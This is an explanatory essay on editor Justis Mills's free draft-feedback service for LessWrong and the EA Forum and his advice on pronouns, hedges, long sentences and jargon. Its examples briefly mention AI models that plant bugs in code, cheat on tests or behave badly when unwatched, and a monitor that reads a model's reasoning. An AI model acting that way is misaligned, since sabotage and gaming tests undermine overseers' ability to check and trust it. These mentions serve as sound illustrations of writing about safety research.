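# Justis Mills on clear writing and the editing of AI safety drafts

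## Who Justis Mills is and how the feedback service works

Justis Mills is a professional editor who gives authors free feedback on drafts before they publish them on two online forums, LessWrong and the EA Forum. LessWrong hosts essays on reasoning and artificial intelligence, and researchers in AI alignment (the attempt to build AI systems that reliably do what people want) use it as a main venue for informal work. The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing as much good as possible with limited money and time. It also carries a fair amount of writing on AI safety.

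Alignment ideas often appear first on these sites, and some are never published elsewhere, so editing matters more here than on an ordinary blog. Referees, and usually a copy editor, read a journal article before it is published, but a forum post may be read by nobody except its author. LessWrong's moderators screen new users' first posts, but they decide whether to accept a post and don't edit it. If a key term changes meaning halfway through, a commenter may well be the first to notice, after other people have already misread the post.

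When the LessWrong team began offering feedback on drafts, it was also worried about posts that were never published. The team argued that some writers hold back good ideas because they dread a silly typo or a fatal flaw that everybody spots at once. They could have a friend check the draft, but they would have to find one and ask for a favour.

Mills wrote in *PSA: The LessWrong Feedback Service* (2025) that he had been an editor in this part of the internet for about a decade. He had also run a literary review and sent detailed feedback on every submission. He described himself as numerate enough to follow most technical drafts, so he may not be able to follow every post that depends on a proof.

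For someone who has edited so much, Mills has written little about writing. The main pieces are these:

- *Editing Advice for LessWrong Users* (2022), with four rules for revising one's own draft: watch the word "this", don't hedge out of habit, break up run-on sentences, and use more links, images and examples. Mills put a copy on the EA Forum.
- The two announcements of the feedback service, one for each forum, from May 2025.
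- "A Pitfall of 'Expertise'", from September 2025.
- Some posts from 2025 and 2026 on chatbots and AI prose, among them "AI Can't Write Good Fiction".

The rest is comments, often a few sentences under somebody else's post.

### Getting a draft read

Every user of the two forums has a score, karma, which depends on other users' votes. As of May 2025 a writer needed at least 100 karma to use the feedback service on LessWrong and at least 200 on the EA Forum. From there it goes like this:

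1. The writer opens the draft in the forum's post editor and clicks the feedback button. A chat window opens in Intercom, a messaging tool that companies mostly use for customer support. Anyone who has turned Intercom off in their settings has to turn it back on, as the LessWrong team warned in an early notice, *You can get feedback on ideas and external drafts too*.
2. Mills asks what sort of feedback the writer wants. It can be typos, grammar, clarity, a sanity check, or whether the piece suits the forum. Someone with a half-formed argument about interpretability might ask only whether the argument hangs together, and leave the commas for another day.
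3. Mills gets access to the text. In LessWrong's standard editor he can put comments and suggested changes directly into the draft, which he can't do for people who write in the plain-text Markdown editor. For the EA Forum, Mills asks authors to share the draft with him in the forum's editor or to send a link to a Google Doc.
4. Comments come back, usually within about a day. On LessWrong they come with a longer written assessment in the chat, unless the author doesn't want one.
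5. The author decides what to keep. Mills is explicit that they can use all of it, pick the bits they like, or throw the whole lot away.

Mills thinks people worry too much about whether they are using the service correctly. He sets no fixed limit on requests. In four years, only one LessWrong user had asked often enough to need slowing down, and nobody on the EA Forum had. Authors can submit a series of posts one at a time or in a batch, and they can submit a piece for their own blog as long as it will also appear on the forum. LessWrong decides case by case on op-eds and academic papers that the author has a reason not to repost. People apparently click the button by accident all the time, and if they say so, Mills won't read the draft.

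The service is free for authors. LessWrong pays for it on its own site. Effective Ventures (EV), a charity that has housed several effective altruist projects, paid for it on the EA Forum.

The one-day turnaround is a target. In 2022 Mills was already aiming for 24 hours but admitted that feedback sometimes took closer to 48. The time of day also matters a little. According to a reply under Mills's *PSA*, a quick answer is most likely in the evening and least likely in the middle of the night, US Eastern time.

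As soon as LessWrong introduced the karma threshold, it drew the objection that people writing their first post need feedback most and have no karma. The team answered that anyone can collect 100 karma just by commenting, and that without some bar most requests would come from users who had put little effort into either the site or their draft. It also said that people below the threshold could message the team and might get an exception. These are reasonable points about managing workload, but they don't do much for an outside researcher with one good draft who doesn't want to spend a month commenting. The EA Forum has a more definite fallback, as its staff invite anyone to write to them with questions or a request for feedback, though they warn that they may be slower and less thorough than Mills.

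The service has also become narrower than the LessWrong team first planned. The team meant to send quick proofreads to a staff member or volunteer, heavier copy-editing to a professional, and questions about biology or machine learning to somebody who knew the subject. Writers could also ask about ideas they hadn't drafted yet. By spring 2022 Mills was handling nearly every request himself, and the 2025 announcement offers his help without promising a specialist's. A numerate editor can catch a conclusion that doesn't follow from the paragraph above it, or a number that changes between the introduction and the results. This isn't peer review, though, and a writer who needs a derivation checked should probably find someone else to do it.

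These terms may be out of date. In late November 2026 the LessWrong announcement still gave the same threshold and promised a turnaround of about a day, but the post may not have been updated if the service changed. The EA Forum figures date from May 2025. LessWrong also rebuilt its post editor in 2026 and moved the settings into side panels, so the button may no longer be at the bottom of the page, where Mills described it. A writer with enough karma can check by opening a draft and looking for the button.

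### How much Mills has edited

Aaron Gertler used to edit EA Forum drafts for free as part of his job at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the forum. In *Editing available for EA Forum drafts*, he offered to read any post before publication. He stopped when he left the job in December 2021, and noted that many people had wanted the service.

In April 2022 a post on the EA Forum, *It could be useful if someone ran a copyediting service*, argued for a shared pool of copy editors because large organisations have their own, while an individual who needs one twice a year won't bother to find and vet one. Oliver Habryka, who leads LessWrong, replied that his site already had a free service. Mills added that he had edited 32 posts through LessWrong that month, which was more than usual "but not by too much", and that he still had time for more.

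That is about one draft a day. At two thirds of that pace, Mills would have read more than 700 drafts over the next three years, by the time of the 2025 announcements. This is a guess from a single month, and the real figure could be much lower or higher. But it gives some idea of the experience behind a remark like "many posters do this". Few people can have read so many LessWrong posts before they were edited.

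Mills sees drafts by LessWrong users who have some standing on the site and want help, many of them specifically with proofreading or clarity. Newcomers without karma and writers who are sure their prose is fine don't click the feedback button. If these writers make different mistakes, Mills's sense of what usually goes wrong could be wrong for them.

Mills also does some work outside the forums' service. In the comments on his *PSA*, one person thanked him for 18 months of copy-editing for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they turn out to be untrustworthy. Another mentioned his help with AIsafety.info, a site that answers common questions about AI risk. One commenter credited a 10% gain in clarity to his constant reminders to say what "this" and "that" referred to, and another now remembers to do this without him. One user found the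 feedback so productive that it led to several further changes, but then other things came up and the draft stayed unpublished.

These are friendly people writing under a friendly announcement, and nobody measured the 10%. Better evidence would be hard to get. An outsider could compare posts that Mills edited with similar posts that he didn't, but most authors don't credit him, and he doesn't disclose his work on a post unless its author does, so readers usually can't tell which posts he edited.

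Mills has also agreed to advise bloggers in person at Inkhaven, a residency where they live together for a month and publish something every day. The organisers planned the third round for November 2026, with about 40 residents. Their first list of advisors, published before the event, includes Mills, the blogger Scott Alexander and the journalist Jesse Singal. Mills had already helped with an earlier blogging event, very probably the first Inkhaven. Writing on LessWrong as JustisMills, he compared that event to a meditation retreat or an athletic conditioning programme, and argued that charging for a place helps ensure people are motivated to get the most out of it.

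### "A Pitfall of 'Expertise'"

Mills has also written about his own editing in "A Pitfall of 'Expertise'", which first appeared on his blog and is listed in LessWrong's *Expertise (topic)* index with the date 5 September 2025. He says that he thinks he is an excellent editor and describes the feelings that come with that belief. He is confident when he pitches his editing, and he feels worse when he learns he has failed at an editing task than when he fails at other sorts of tasks.

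If news of a mistake hurts most in the one area where you think you're good, you have a motive to explain the mistake away, for example by deciding that the author misread your comment or that the sentence was hopeless to begin with. But you also do most of your work in that area, so looking honestly at your mistakes would help most there.

In the comments, Mills was fairly relaxed about all this. He wrote that for him the problem "solves itself instantly" once he notices it in a given case. He mostly tries not to think of himself as an expert, though he suspects that being a professional at something creates odd psychological incentives. It's hard to know how reassuring this is, because noticing the problem is the difficult part and nobody can count the cases they missed.

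There are some signs that Mills takes correction. Three months after writing "AI Can't Write Good Fiction", he announced that he had changed his view and gave most of the credit to one commenter, Kaj Sotala. He has also shifted on a much smaller matter. He grew up with the American habit of putting a comma inside the closing quotation mark and used to find it elegant, but after years of technical drafts it has begun to strike him as imprecise, because the person quoted may not have written a comma there. He says he has thanked critics who pointed out something he missed and hasn't felt diminished by it.

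How much an author should trust a suggestion made in the chat depends on what it changes. The author can check a corrected typo in a second, but a reworded sentence takes longer because only the author knows what the original was meant to claim. Suppose a draft contains the sentence "The model fails when the prompt is long and ambiguous", and an editor proposes the crisper "The model fails on long or ambiguous prompts". The new version reads better, but it also claims that the model fails on long prompts that are perfectly clear, which the author may never have tested. An editor with ten years' practice can make this mistake as easily as anyone, because nothing on the page shows which experiments the author ran. The author should reject the suggestion and tell Mills why, since he may not find out about the mistake otherwise.

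## Revising sentences: unclear "this", repeated hedges and excessive length

*Editing Advice for LessWrong Users* (11 April 2022) lists Mills's four rules in decreasing order of confidence. He is surest of the rule about the word "this" and least sure of the one about adding links, images, examples and commas. The first three rules deal with single sentences.

Mills made up all the example texts to resemble the drafts he edits, and he doesn't vouch for the opinions in them. Because they are invented, they illustrate each fault but aren't evidence of how common it is. He also tells readers to "reverse advice as necessary", since some people need to hear the opposite. For example, a writer whose commenters keep catching them overclaiming probably needs more hedges. Mills leaves readers to decide which advice they need.

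### "This" with no noun after it

Many sentences on LessWrong begin with "this", and the reader has to work out what it refers to. In an example Mills made up, a writer reports that key figures have been shortening their AI timelines (estimates of how soon AI will match or overtake humans) because major advances keep coming. The writer begins the next sentence with "This is especially worrying" and draws a contrast with talk a few years earlier of an "AI winter", a slump in funding and interest.

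"This" could mean the shorter timelines or the technical advances. Mills decides it must mean the timelines, because the sentence goes on to compare "this" with discussions, and a change in people's expectations is more like a discussion than a technical advance is. But readers only reach that clue near the end of the sentence, and then have to go back. Rereading usually takes a few seconds. At worst, Mills thinks, readers get overloaded and start skimming without noticing, though he offers only his impression as an editor and no reading data to support the claim about skimming.

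Mills doesn't print a repaired version. Replacing "this" with its antecedent gives something like "These shorter timelines are especially worrying", which makes it easier to notice the question of why it would be worrying that some researchers changed their estimates. Presumably the author is afraid that powerful AI will arrive before anyone knows how to make it safe, and the estimates are only evidence that it might. A better repair would be "If they are right, we have less time to prepare than we thought." Mills says that "this" does more than anything else to make the posts he reviews feel hand-wavy, as if the author weren't quite sure what they were saying, and in this example the author may not have been.

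A writer can find unclear references by searching the draft for "this" and "that", asking what each one refers to, and putting in the antecedent wherever there is doubt. Mills finds that "this" is by far the more common problem but doesn't explain why. One likely reason authors miss an unclear "this" is that they already know what they meant, so the word looks fine when they reread, whereas a search makes them check each use.

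Some uses of "this" are clear enough to keep. Mills's own post contains "This (gasp!) is a virtue" right after a sentence with only one plausible antecedent. His rewrites also use "this issue" and "this fact", where the noun shows what sort of thing "this" refers to. In a footnote, he says he cut a "this" from his introduction.

*Academic writing* (2024), a blog post about research papers, calls ambiguous antecedents the most common error in academic prose and treats any sentence that opens with "This" and a verb as suspect. Searching only for those openings saves time in a long draft. The post offers two repairs for "Wang et al. found X. This implies Y": "X implies Y" and "This finding implies Y". The two repairs can mean different things. If X is that a model cheats on its tests, the cheating implies that the model's scores are too high, while the fact that Wang's group found it may imply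 that their detection method works.

The rule Mills is surest of has long been standard advice in style guides. *Prescription and reality in advanced academic writing*, an article about such guides, notes that they often tell academics to make clear what a pronoun refers to.

Some users say the habit stayed with them, including the commenter on Mills's *PSA* who no longer needs his reminders. A reader of the 2022 post called replacing "it" and "this" with real nouns perhaps the most legible improvement in their writing in several years. Under *Editing Advice for EA Forum Users*, the EA Forum copy of that post, a non-native speaker thanked Mills and admitted to overusing "this". These commenters are self-selected, since anyone who ran the search once and forgot about it had little reason to comment. They are also judging their own prose, although the rule is meant to help their readers.

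### Hedging out of habit

A hedge is a word or phrase that marks a claim as uncertain, such as "might" or "I suspect". Mills doesn't want authors to remove every hedge. He says LessWrong users care about making accurate claims, which he calls a virtue. But they also learn that hedging looks responsible, and then they hedge whether or not they have thought about how sure they are. Mills calls this habit Goodharting, which means pursuing a sign of something good until it no longer indicates the good thing.

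Mills's example is about insect suffering. The imaginary author points out that insects are the most numerous animals, then writes that "it may be that", if their suffering matters morally at all, "I believe it could swamp almost any other considerations" about animal welfare. Taken literally, "it may be" applies to "I believe", so the author is speculating about whether they hold a belief. Mills objects that the author has direct access to their own beliefs and can just state them. Although people can be unsure what they believe, this author was trying to make a point about insects.

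Mills revises a sentence with repeated hedges so that its author believes that if insects can suffer in a morally relevant way, their total suffering might exceed that of larger animals. The revision has one hedge on the belief and one on the outcome, and it keeps the condition about moral relevance. Mills rejects a version with no hedges as misleading.

The revision also weakens the claim. One total of suffering can exceed another by 1% without swamping it, and "almost any other considerations" covers more than the suffering of larger animals. It might include, for example, whether anybody can help insects. The weaker claim is easier to defend, but an author who meant the stronger one could have kept it and still cut the extra hedge.

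Mills says not to hedge the same claim several times in the same way, but he gives no test for spotting when two hedges do that. A writer can ask what they would have to find out to delete each one. If a single discovery would let them delete both, one hedge is redundant. In "The filter may possibly block the attack", trying the filter against the attack would settle both "may" and "possibly". In "The filter may reduce the risk of a leak", a good test could remove "may", but "risk" would still belong there because a filter that works can miss things.

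In the insect sentence, learning whether insects suffer in a way that matters would remove the need for "if". Learning how much they suffer compared with larger animals would remove the need for both "might" and "I believe", so Mills's repair arguably still has one hedge too many. The best defence of "I believe" is that it shows the comparison is the author's own judgement, not a published estimate.

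In *Modal Concord*, Hedde Zeijlstra argues that two words like "may" and "possibly" often work as a single expression of possibility, much as "I didn't see nothing" has only one negative meaning in many dialects. But in an experiment reported in *Linguistic and Social Meaning Match*, participants rated a speaker who said "may possibly" as less committed than one who said "may". Cutting "possibly" could therefore make an author sound a bit surer. An author who wants to avoid this can write "there is a small chance" or give a number.

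### Breaking up long sentences

Mills uses "run-on" for any sentence that is too long to read easily. Grammarians use the term more narrowly, for clauses joined without proper punctuation. He sees two reasons for long sentences on LessWrong. The first is that the ideas are often complicated, and writers are used to giving each idea one sentence. The second is some Goodharting, as many of the site's top authors have a breathless style with little punctuation and others try to copy it. Mills thinks the style is fine for people who are good at it but dangerous for beginners.

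Mills objects to very long sentences partly because he hears text in an inner voice, and these are harder for people who read that way. He suspects that they overload other readers too. Writers can also get lost in them, which leads to sloppy thinking and more hedges.

His example uses some technical terms. Training a neural network is a search for settings that score well, and this search is called the outer optimizer. It can produce a network that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. Researchers call such a network a mesa-optimizer, and its goal may differ from the one its developers intended. A myopic system pursues only immediate results. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a network.

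The original is one sentence of 49 words. Its author says that mesa-optimizers are a worry even if the outer optimizer is myopic, that nobody has a promising solution, and that interpretability tools could help. Mills's rewrite has 67 words in three sentences of 13, 19 and 35 words. It is more than a third longer, and its last sentence would still count as long in most places. The claims have also changed in several ways:

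| Point | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Why a myopic outer optimizer isn't enough | No reason given | The mesa-optimizer might not be myopic |
| Existing remedies | No promising solutions | No current techniques |
| Interpretability tools | Could help if robust | Seem promising |
| What to stop | Mesa-optimizers | Dangerous mesa-optimizers |

The first change is a clear improvement, because the original left out the reason. The next two are riskier, because someone who thinks interpretability is a long shot could agree that robust tools would help without calling them promising. The last change implies that some mesa-optimizers are harmless, which the original author may not believe. Mills wrote both versions, so there was no other author to object to the changes.

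Mills accepts the 18 extra words because readers can now "take issue with the individual points atomically", where before they might only have had a vague feeling that something was off. For example, a reader could argue that a myopic training process would rarely produce a mesa-optimizer with long-term goals, without addressing interpretability. The added length seems justified because commenters do much of the checking on these forums.

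Other people would start by cutting. A commenter on the EA Forum copy, who used to manage writers and editors, suggested imagining a payment of $1,000 for every word removed, and said that their writers could typically cut 20–50% with minimal loss of information. *My checklist for publishing a blog post* (2023), which borrows a few items from Mills, also includes a check, absent from Mills's post, for whether each section and paragraph could be cut. An author can delete what the reader doesn't need and then use some of the saved space to add missing reasons. But the better of the two mesa-optimizer versions is the longer one, so length alone doesn't show which draft is better.

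Mills gives no search command for finding long sentences. One way to find those that need revising is to count the claims in a sentence that a reader could deny separately; the mesa-optimizer sentence has three. Mills warns that the repair sometimes means replacing the whole sentence, and that an outside editor may not have the nerve or the time to suggest it.

### An example with all three repairs

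The following example is invented and doesn't come from Mills. Researchers are testing a monitor, a program that reads an AI model's written reasoning and looks for bugs that the model has planted in code. A draft of their post contains this sentence:

> The monitor missed more bugs once we shortened the model's reasoning and it also raised more false alarms, and this might suggest that I think it could possibly depend on the reasoning, although we only tried one model so it may not generalise.

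After revision it reads:

> The monitor missed more bugs and raised more false alarms once we shortened the model's reasoning. The missed bugs suggest that the monitor depends on the reasoning. We tried only one model, so other models may give a different result.

"This" could have meant the missed bugs, the false alarms or both, so the author had to specify which. "Might", "I think", "could" and "possibly" all expressed the same doubt about why the monitor got worse, so "suggest" is enough. "May" stays because it expresses a separate doubt about other models, which more experiments on the first model wouldn't resolve. The revision has 41 words, two fewer than the original, because cutting the hedges offset the words added by splitting the sentence.

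A reader can now object that the shorter reasoning may have changed the bugs themselves and made them harder to spot. If the authors think it probably did, they should say so and use a weaker word than "suggest".

### Wentworth on how you came to a belief

A hedge shows that an author is unsure but gives little indication of why. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, addresses the why in *How To Write Quickly While Maintaining Epistemic Rigor* (August 2021), which is for people who have a good idea, get stuck researching the evidence and never publish. He tells them to describe what actually led them to the belief instead of trying to justify it.

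In his main example, he looked up the peak populations of premodern empires and found that most of the big ones reached only around 60–80 million people. He then checked when the United States reached that size and found that it had passed 60 million by the 1890 census, which had to be automated because a hand count might not have finished before the next census began. He thought older empires had perhaps stopped growing because they couldn't process enough information.

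Wentworth puts little confidence in the theory because he thought of it after seeing the numbers. If he had predicted in advance that automation would begin at that size, the same numbers would have been impressive confirmation. A reader can't judge the theory without knowing whether it came before the numbers, and a writer can't convey that by repeating "might".

Wentworth and Mills both want authors to publish uncertain claims and to be accurate about the uncertainty. Mills adjusts the hedges inside the sentence, while Wentworth would add an account of how the author reached the claim. For the insect claim, the author might say that they had compared rough population figures but hadn't looked into how much an individual insect suffers. That account would be longer than Mills's repair but more useful to someone deciding whether to believe the claim. It wouldn't fix an unclear "this", and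 Wentworth adds that an honest account of one's thinking also needs a clear explanation.

His post has a score of 521 on LessWrong's *writing communication method* page, about twice the 254 for Mills's post. A high score doesn't show that the advice works as intended. One reviewer couldn't recall it ever helping them write faster, and thought it had probably made them more rigorous instead.

### Alexander on small dishonesties and strict rules

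Mills and Scott Alexander both gave feedback to writers at the first Inkhaven, as one resident recalls in *I Went To A Writing Retreat And All I Got Are These*. Alexander published his own advice, *Half A Month Of Consolation Writing Advice*, during the second, in 2026. He thinks a lot of awkward prose comes from small dishonesties the writer may not have noticed. One writer he advised couldn't get the end of a personal essay to sound right. It described recovering their faith in humanity, but it turned out that they mostly still hoped to recover it.

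Mills also treats unclear wording as a possible sign of unclear thought. An author who can't put a term into their own words, he says, may discover that they never had a crisp meaning in mind. Alexander is more concerned with authors who know what they think but write something slightly different. If an author believes that a point is mostly true but can't answer one objection, he says, the thesis should say both things. Searching for "this" won't reveal that sort of problem, because an essay can have clear antecedents throughout and still not say quite what its author believes.

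They disagree more about method. Alexander imagines sending writers to a mountaintop for thirty years to practise under a strict rule, such as no hedging at all. They would learn to write "Snow is white", and afterwards could return to a normal hedge like "Snow is probably white". So he ends up close to Mills, with one hedge where there is real doubt. But during the ban, writers would have to make the flat claim about insects that Mills calls misleading. It seems safer to try the ban on a private draft and restore the necessary hedges before publishing.

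Another of Alexander's rules is to avoid the first person. He sees no need for "I think the evidence shows", because readers already know whose essay it is. He admits he breaks this rule constantly. Following it would remove Mills's "I believe" but leave "might".

Alexander's fixes for tangled sentences also tend to shorten them. He changes "John was the person who we were looking for" to "We were looking for John", which loses at most some emphasis. Straightening the word order wouldn't be enough to fix the mesa-optimizer sentence, because it packs several claims together and leaves out a reason.

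In *On Writing #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through Alexander's list and agreed with both the practice rules and the advice to untangle sentences. He added that writers shouldn't spend too long on the mountaintop, and that a tangled sentence is fine if the writer knows why it is tangled.

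## Writing for readers who know less than you expect

Mills's fourth rule is to use more links, images, examples and commas. It rests on more general advice in *Editing Advice for LessWrong Users* to write for people who know significantly less than your intended audience. A researcher writing for interpretability specialists would try to write something a machine learning student could follow.

Mills describes a lot of LessWrong as high-context writing, which relies on terms and background that authors expect readers to already know. He thinks authors may overestimate how much their readers understand and how long they will pay attention. Authors may also overestimate how closely readers' understanding of a term matches their own, which can lead to misunderstandings even if every reader is an expert.

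His example is "Goodhart", named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Some people use it to mean that a measure stops being a good measure once somebody makes it a goal. Others mean that the objective people state and the one they vaguely intend "diverge dangerously at the limit". Mills says these meanings are similar but can lead to quite different plans. Suppose a post warns that developers will Goodhart a safety score. One reader thinks this means developers will tune their models to the test until the score no longer shows which models are safe, and suggests keeping a second test secret. Another imagines a powerful system pursuing the score so hard that it does something terrible, which a secret test wouldn't stop. The two could argue for some time before noticing that they understand "Goodhart" differently.

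Mills worries that newcomers will meet too many unfamiliar terms and acronyms and give up. They at least know that they don't understand, unlike the two experts, who think they do.

Mills used "Goodharting" twice in the same post before warning about it, but both times he then described what he meant, so a reader who had never seen the word could work out its meaning.

### Links, definitions and examples

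Mills is least confident in the rule "use more links". One reader commented that they preferred definitions in the text or in footnotes, because linked pages change, people who save an article to read offline can't follow the links, and the linked definition may differ slightly from what the author means. Mills replied that this criticism was part of the reason for his low confidence. He likes links mostly as an alternative to nothing, since they are an easy way to help readers who lack some background. For really central terms, he thinks it is better for authors to summarise in their own words.

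Another reader disliked any links in the middle of a text, because each one made them stop and decide whether the other page would be more interesting. That seems a fair complaint about a paragraph with eight links. None of these objections is to the advice to write for people who know less, so Mills may doubt the links more than the advice.

Mills spends less time on images and examples, which he says give readers more chances for something to "click". In his own worked examples, he adds links and commas but no pictures. One commenter on *Editing Advice for EA Forum Users* admitted publishing a list of 90 mental models without examples, which made some of them impossible to understand.

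### The "fire alarm" sentence

Mills's imaginary author writes that it is "clearly past time for someone to pull the fire alarm", but that it isn't clear what the mechanism is or who could pull it. The author is talking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, but never mentions AGI. A reader who doesn't know the phrase might reasonably think the author means a literal fire alarm.

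Mills first adds a link to the essay that introduced the phrase, and a comma before "but", which separates what the author wants from what the author doesn't know. He thinks these two changes already make the sentence much better for readers.

To add the link, though, the author has to find the essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, begins with a 1968 experiment in which Latané and Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when they started coughing. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky thinks people hold back because they are afraid of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave. He argues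 that there is no such alarm for AGI, and the author's link would send readers to that argument.

So Mills drops the term. In his last version, he writes that it is past time for people to know that AGI is dangerously close, but that it isn't clear how best to tell the top labs, governments and perhaps the public. A reader who thinks AGI is decades away can now see exactly what to object to, because the metaphor no longer hides the claim.

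Mills's version slightly changes the original author's question, from who could raise the alarm to how to get the message across. An author who wanted to discuss whether governments or the labs' own staff should give the warning would have lost their topic.

Mills also says the danger should be "common knowledge", a term with the same problem as "Goodhart". In everyday English it means that most people know something, but in game theory it means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The game theory meaning is closer to what an alarm provides, because the students could all see the smoke but didn't know what the others made of it. If someone briefed each government privately, every government would know about the danger without knowing that the others knew. Mills could also have explained the acronym "AGI" for newcomers.

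### What removing a term can reveal

Mills calls it "a feature, not a bug" when an author tries to replace a term and finds that they had no precise meaning in mind.

For example, an author who has written that a model "isn't really aligned" could try saying it without the word "aligned". They might find that they mean the model lies to users, which is more informative and easier to test. They might mean that it would behave badly if nobody were watching, which needs different evidence. Or they might be unable to restate the claim at all, in which case linking to a definition of alignment won't help.

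An author who can't define a term may still have a clear idea, because people can be good at using a concept and bad at explaining it. *Limits to legibility*, an EA Forum post about reasoning that is hard to spell out, uses the Go-playing program AlphaGo as an example. A person can follow AlphaGo's search through possible moves as a sequence of board positions, but nobody can read its neural network's evaluation of a position in the same way. An experienced researcher's sense that an experiment looks wrong may be similarly hard to explain. A researcher who can't define the problem would do better to describe a few cases that prompted the feeling than to delete the claim.

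### The closing example

Mills ends with a 48-word sentence that has most of the faults he has discussed. Its author says top researchers are exploring "corrigibility, interpretability, safety through debate and myopia". The author thinks the general consensus is that none of them "seems particularly likely to be promising yet", and doubts that more money "or even more marginal researchers" would help very much "with this".

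The terms need explaining first. A corrigible AI lets people correct it or switch it off without resisting. In safety through debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. The hope is that the judge will spot a false claim more easily when an opponent points out what is wrong with it. Interpretability and myopia came up in the mesa-optimizer example. The list mixes properties that a system could have (corrigibility and myopia) with things that researchers do (debate and interpretability), so grouping them by kind makes it easier to follow.

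The missing comma also matters here. Without one after "debate", "safety through debate and myopia" could be a single approach that uses both.

Next come the hedges. A promising approach is one that may well work, so "likely to be promising" puts one probability on top of another. "I think" can stay, since the author hasn't polled anybody. "Marginal" is an economist's word for additional, but a stranger could read "even more marginal researchers" as researchers who are even less good, so it should go. Finally, the author has to decide what "this" refers to. The following revision assumes that it means the approaches on the list and others like them:

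> Top researchers are trying many ways to make advanced AI safe. Some want to build systems that accept correction (corrigibility) or pursue only immediate results (myopia). Others study what goes on inside a network (interpretability) or have two AI systems argue in front of a human judge (debate). I think researchers generally agree that none of these looks especially promising yet. Worse, it isn't clear that more money or people would help much with any of them.

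The revision has 79 words, and an alignment researcher wouldn't need about a third of them. Mills's own rewrite has 69. He links the terms instead of explaining them, and admits that he may not have chosen the best links. He also adds the comma after "debate" and splits the text into three sentences.

However, his middle sentence changes the meaning. The original author reported a consensus that none of the directions is promising, while Mills writes that there is "no consensus view" that any of them is. Suppose 100 researchers are split evenly into four camps, each excited about one direction and convinced that the other three are hopeless. Mills's sentence would be true, because no direction has more than 25 supporters, but the original would be false, because every researcher thinks one direction is promising. If they all agreed that no direction was promising, both sentences would be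 true. Mills's claim is therefore weaker, and the difference could matter to a funder, who might back all four camps after reading his version but look for new ideas after reading the original.

Mills also weakens the point about money. The original author doubts that money would help very much, but Mills says only that it wouldn't "necessarily do the trick", which could be true even if money helped a great deal. He leaves out the word "yet" and adds that it isn't clear how to find new avenues of research, which the original author never mentioned.

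Mills says the rewrite is easier to disagree with, but it is harder to refute. One good-sized group of enthusiasts would refute the original claim about consensus, while refuting Mills's version would take near-universal agreement that some direction was promising. Perhaps he weakened the claim on purpose, since the imaginary author has no survey to cite, but he doesn't say so.

An editor working on someone else's draft shouldn't weaken a claim without asking. Sophie Alpert (2026) argues in *There are no lossless transformations of natural-language text* that every rewording changes the meaning, and that information is lost when whoever rewords the text knows less than the author. She was writing a policy on AI writing for engineers at her company, but her closing example shows a human editor losing information in the same way. Mills warns in his *PSA* that language models often change what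 the author meant when they reword text for clarity.

An author can check a suggested rewording by trying to imagine a situation, such as the four camps, in which one version is true and the other false. An editor who isn't sure can ask, "Do they agree that it's all hopeless, or do they just disagree?" and leave the sentence alone until the author answers.

### Structure and summaries

The 2022 post has no rule about headings, summaries or the order of an argument, though Mills structures the post itself carefully. He lists all four rules near the top, then gives a problem, a solution and an example for each. None of the roughly twenty recent comments listed under his username, JustisMills, in early 2026 is about structure or summaries either. Their topics include babies, GPT-5 and the price of restaurant meals.

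His closest advice on this comes from *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* (July 2025), which is mainly for people whose big idea came out of long conversations with a chatbot. He tells them to write the idea up without help. Before drafting, he suggests, they should fit the simplest version into a few sentences and see "if it bounces off people", which presumably means checking whether people understand it and care. He doesn't say whether those sentences should appear in the finished post. The test takes little effort for someone with a half-formed alignment proposal, since a friend can read a few sentences much faster than a long document.

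Other people on the EA Forum have written more about structure. *Using the "executive summary" style* (2022), by an AI governance researcher who posts as "deep", recommends borrowing habits from policy briefs, whose readers must decide quickly. It advises putting the key points first and stating the actual conclusions, because a busy reader learns nothing from "in this section I will discuss". It also recommends lists and bold type to make skimming easier. Mills has since complained about both, so he might not accept that advice.

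The same researcher wants headings to state an idea, such as "X implies Y", rather than just name a subject. For the bug-finding monitor in the previous section, "Shorter reasoning makes the monitor miss more bugs" would be more useful than "Results". A commenter on Mills's EA Forum post also recommends descriptive headings, because most people will skim and want to jump to the parts that interest them.

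That commenter and another under the executive summary post both suggest structuring a post as a pyramid, but they mean different things. One means that readers should get each piece of information when they need it, so that they never have to jump around. The other means the consultant Barbara Minto's pyramid principle, which puts the main message first and the support after it. An author who puts the conclusion first may have to use a term that isn't fully defined until page three. The author can fix this by explaining the term briefly in the summary.

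Will Aldred gave similar advice to junior researchers studying existential risks, which are dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. His August 2022 post on this feedback is in the EA Forum's *Writing advice* index. He wanted a summary to give the reader about 80% of the value of the whole post, much more than most academic abstracts give, and each section to start with its conclusion. He also told researchers to state a conclusion even when they weren't confident, since they now knew more about the topic than almost anyone who would read the paper.

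Some of his feedback would fit Mills's fourth rule. He told authors to link jargon at first use, and asked one of them who "we" were. If an author couldn't quickly find a definition for a term that wasn't central, he suggested making up a sensible one and moving on. That is fine if the author includes the definition in the text. Otherwise, a reader who knows the term's usual meaning will run into the "Goodhart" problem again.

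People resist writing summaries because they think their point is too complicated to explain briefly. A commenter under the executive summary post thought so for about eight months, then tried it and found it was usually possible. A member of the EA Forum's team raised a better objection, that some people would read only the summary and miss the reasoning, which is often the most valuable part. The answer was that a good summary can include the main reasons too. "We think the monitor depends on written reasoning" gives a reader nothing to assess, but adding the ten words "because it missed more bugs when we shortened the reasoning" gives them the evidence.

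### Claims that readers can check

Mills likes his closing rewrite because readers can disagree with it more easily. Elizabeth (2022), a blogger who checks claims in nonfiction books, develops the same preference into a theory in *Epistemic Legibility*. She argues that being easy to argue with is a virtue separate from being right. Even a wrong figure for England's GDP in 1700 is easy to check if it is precise and comes with a stated method and source, whereas nobody can tell what would count against "Historically, England was rich."

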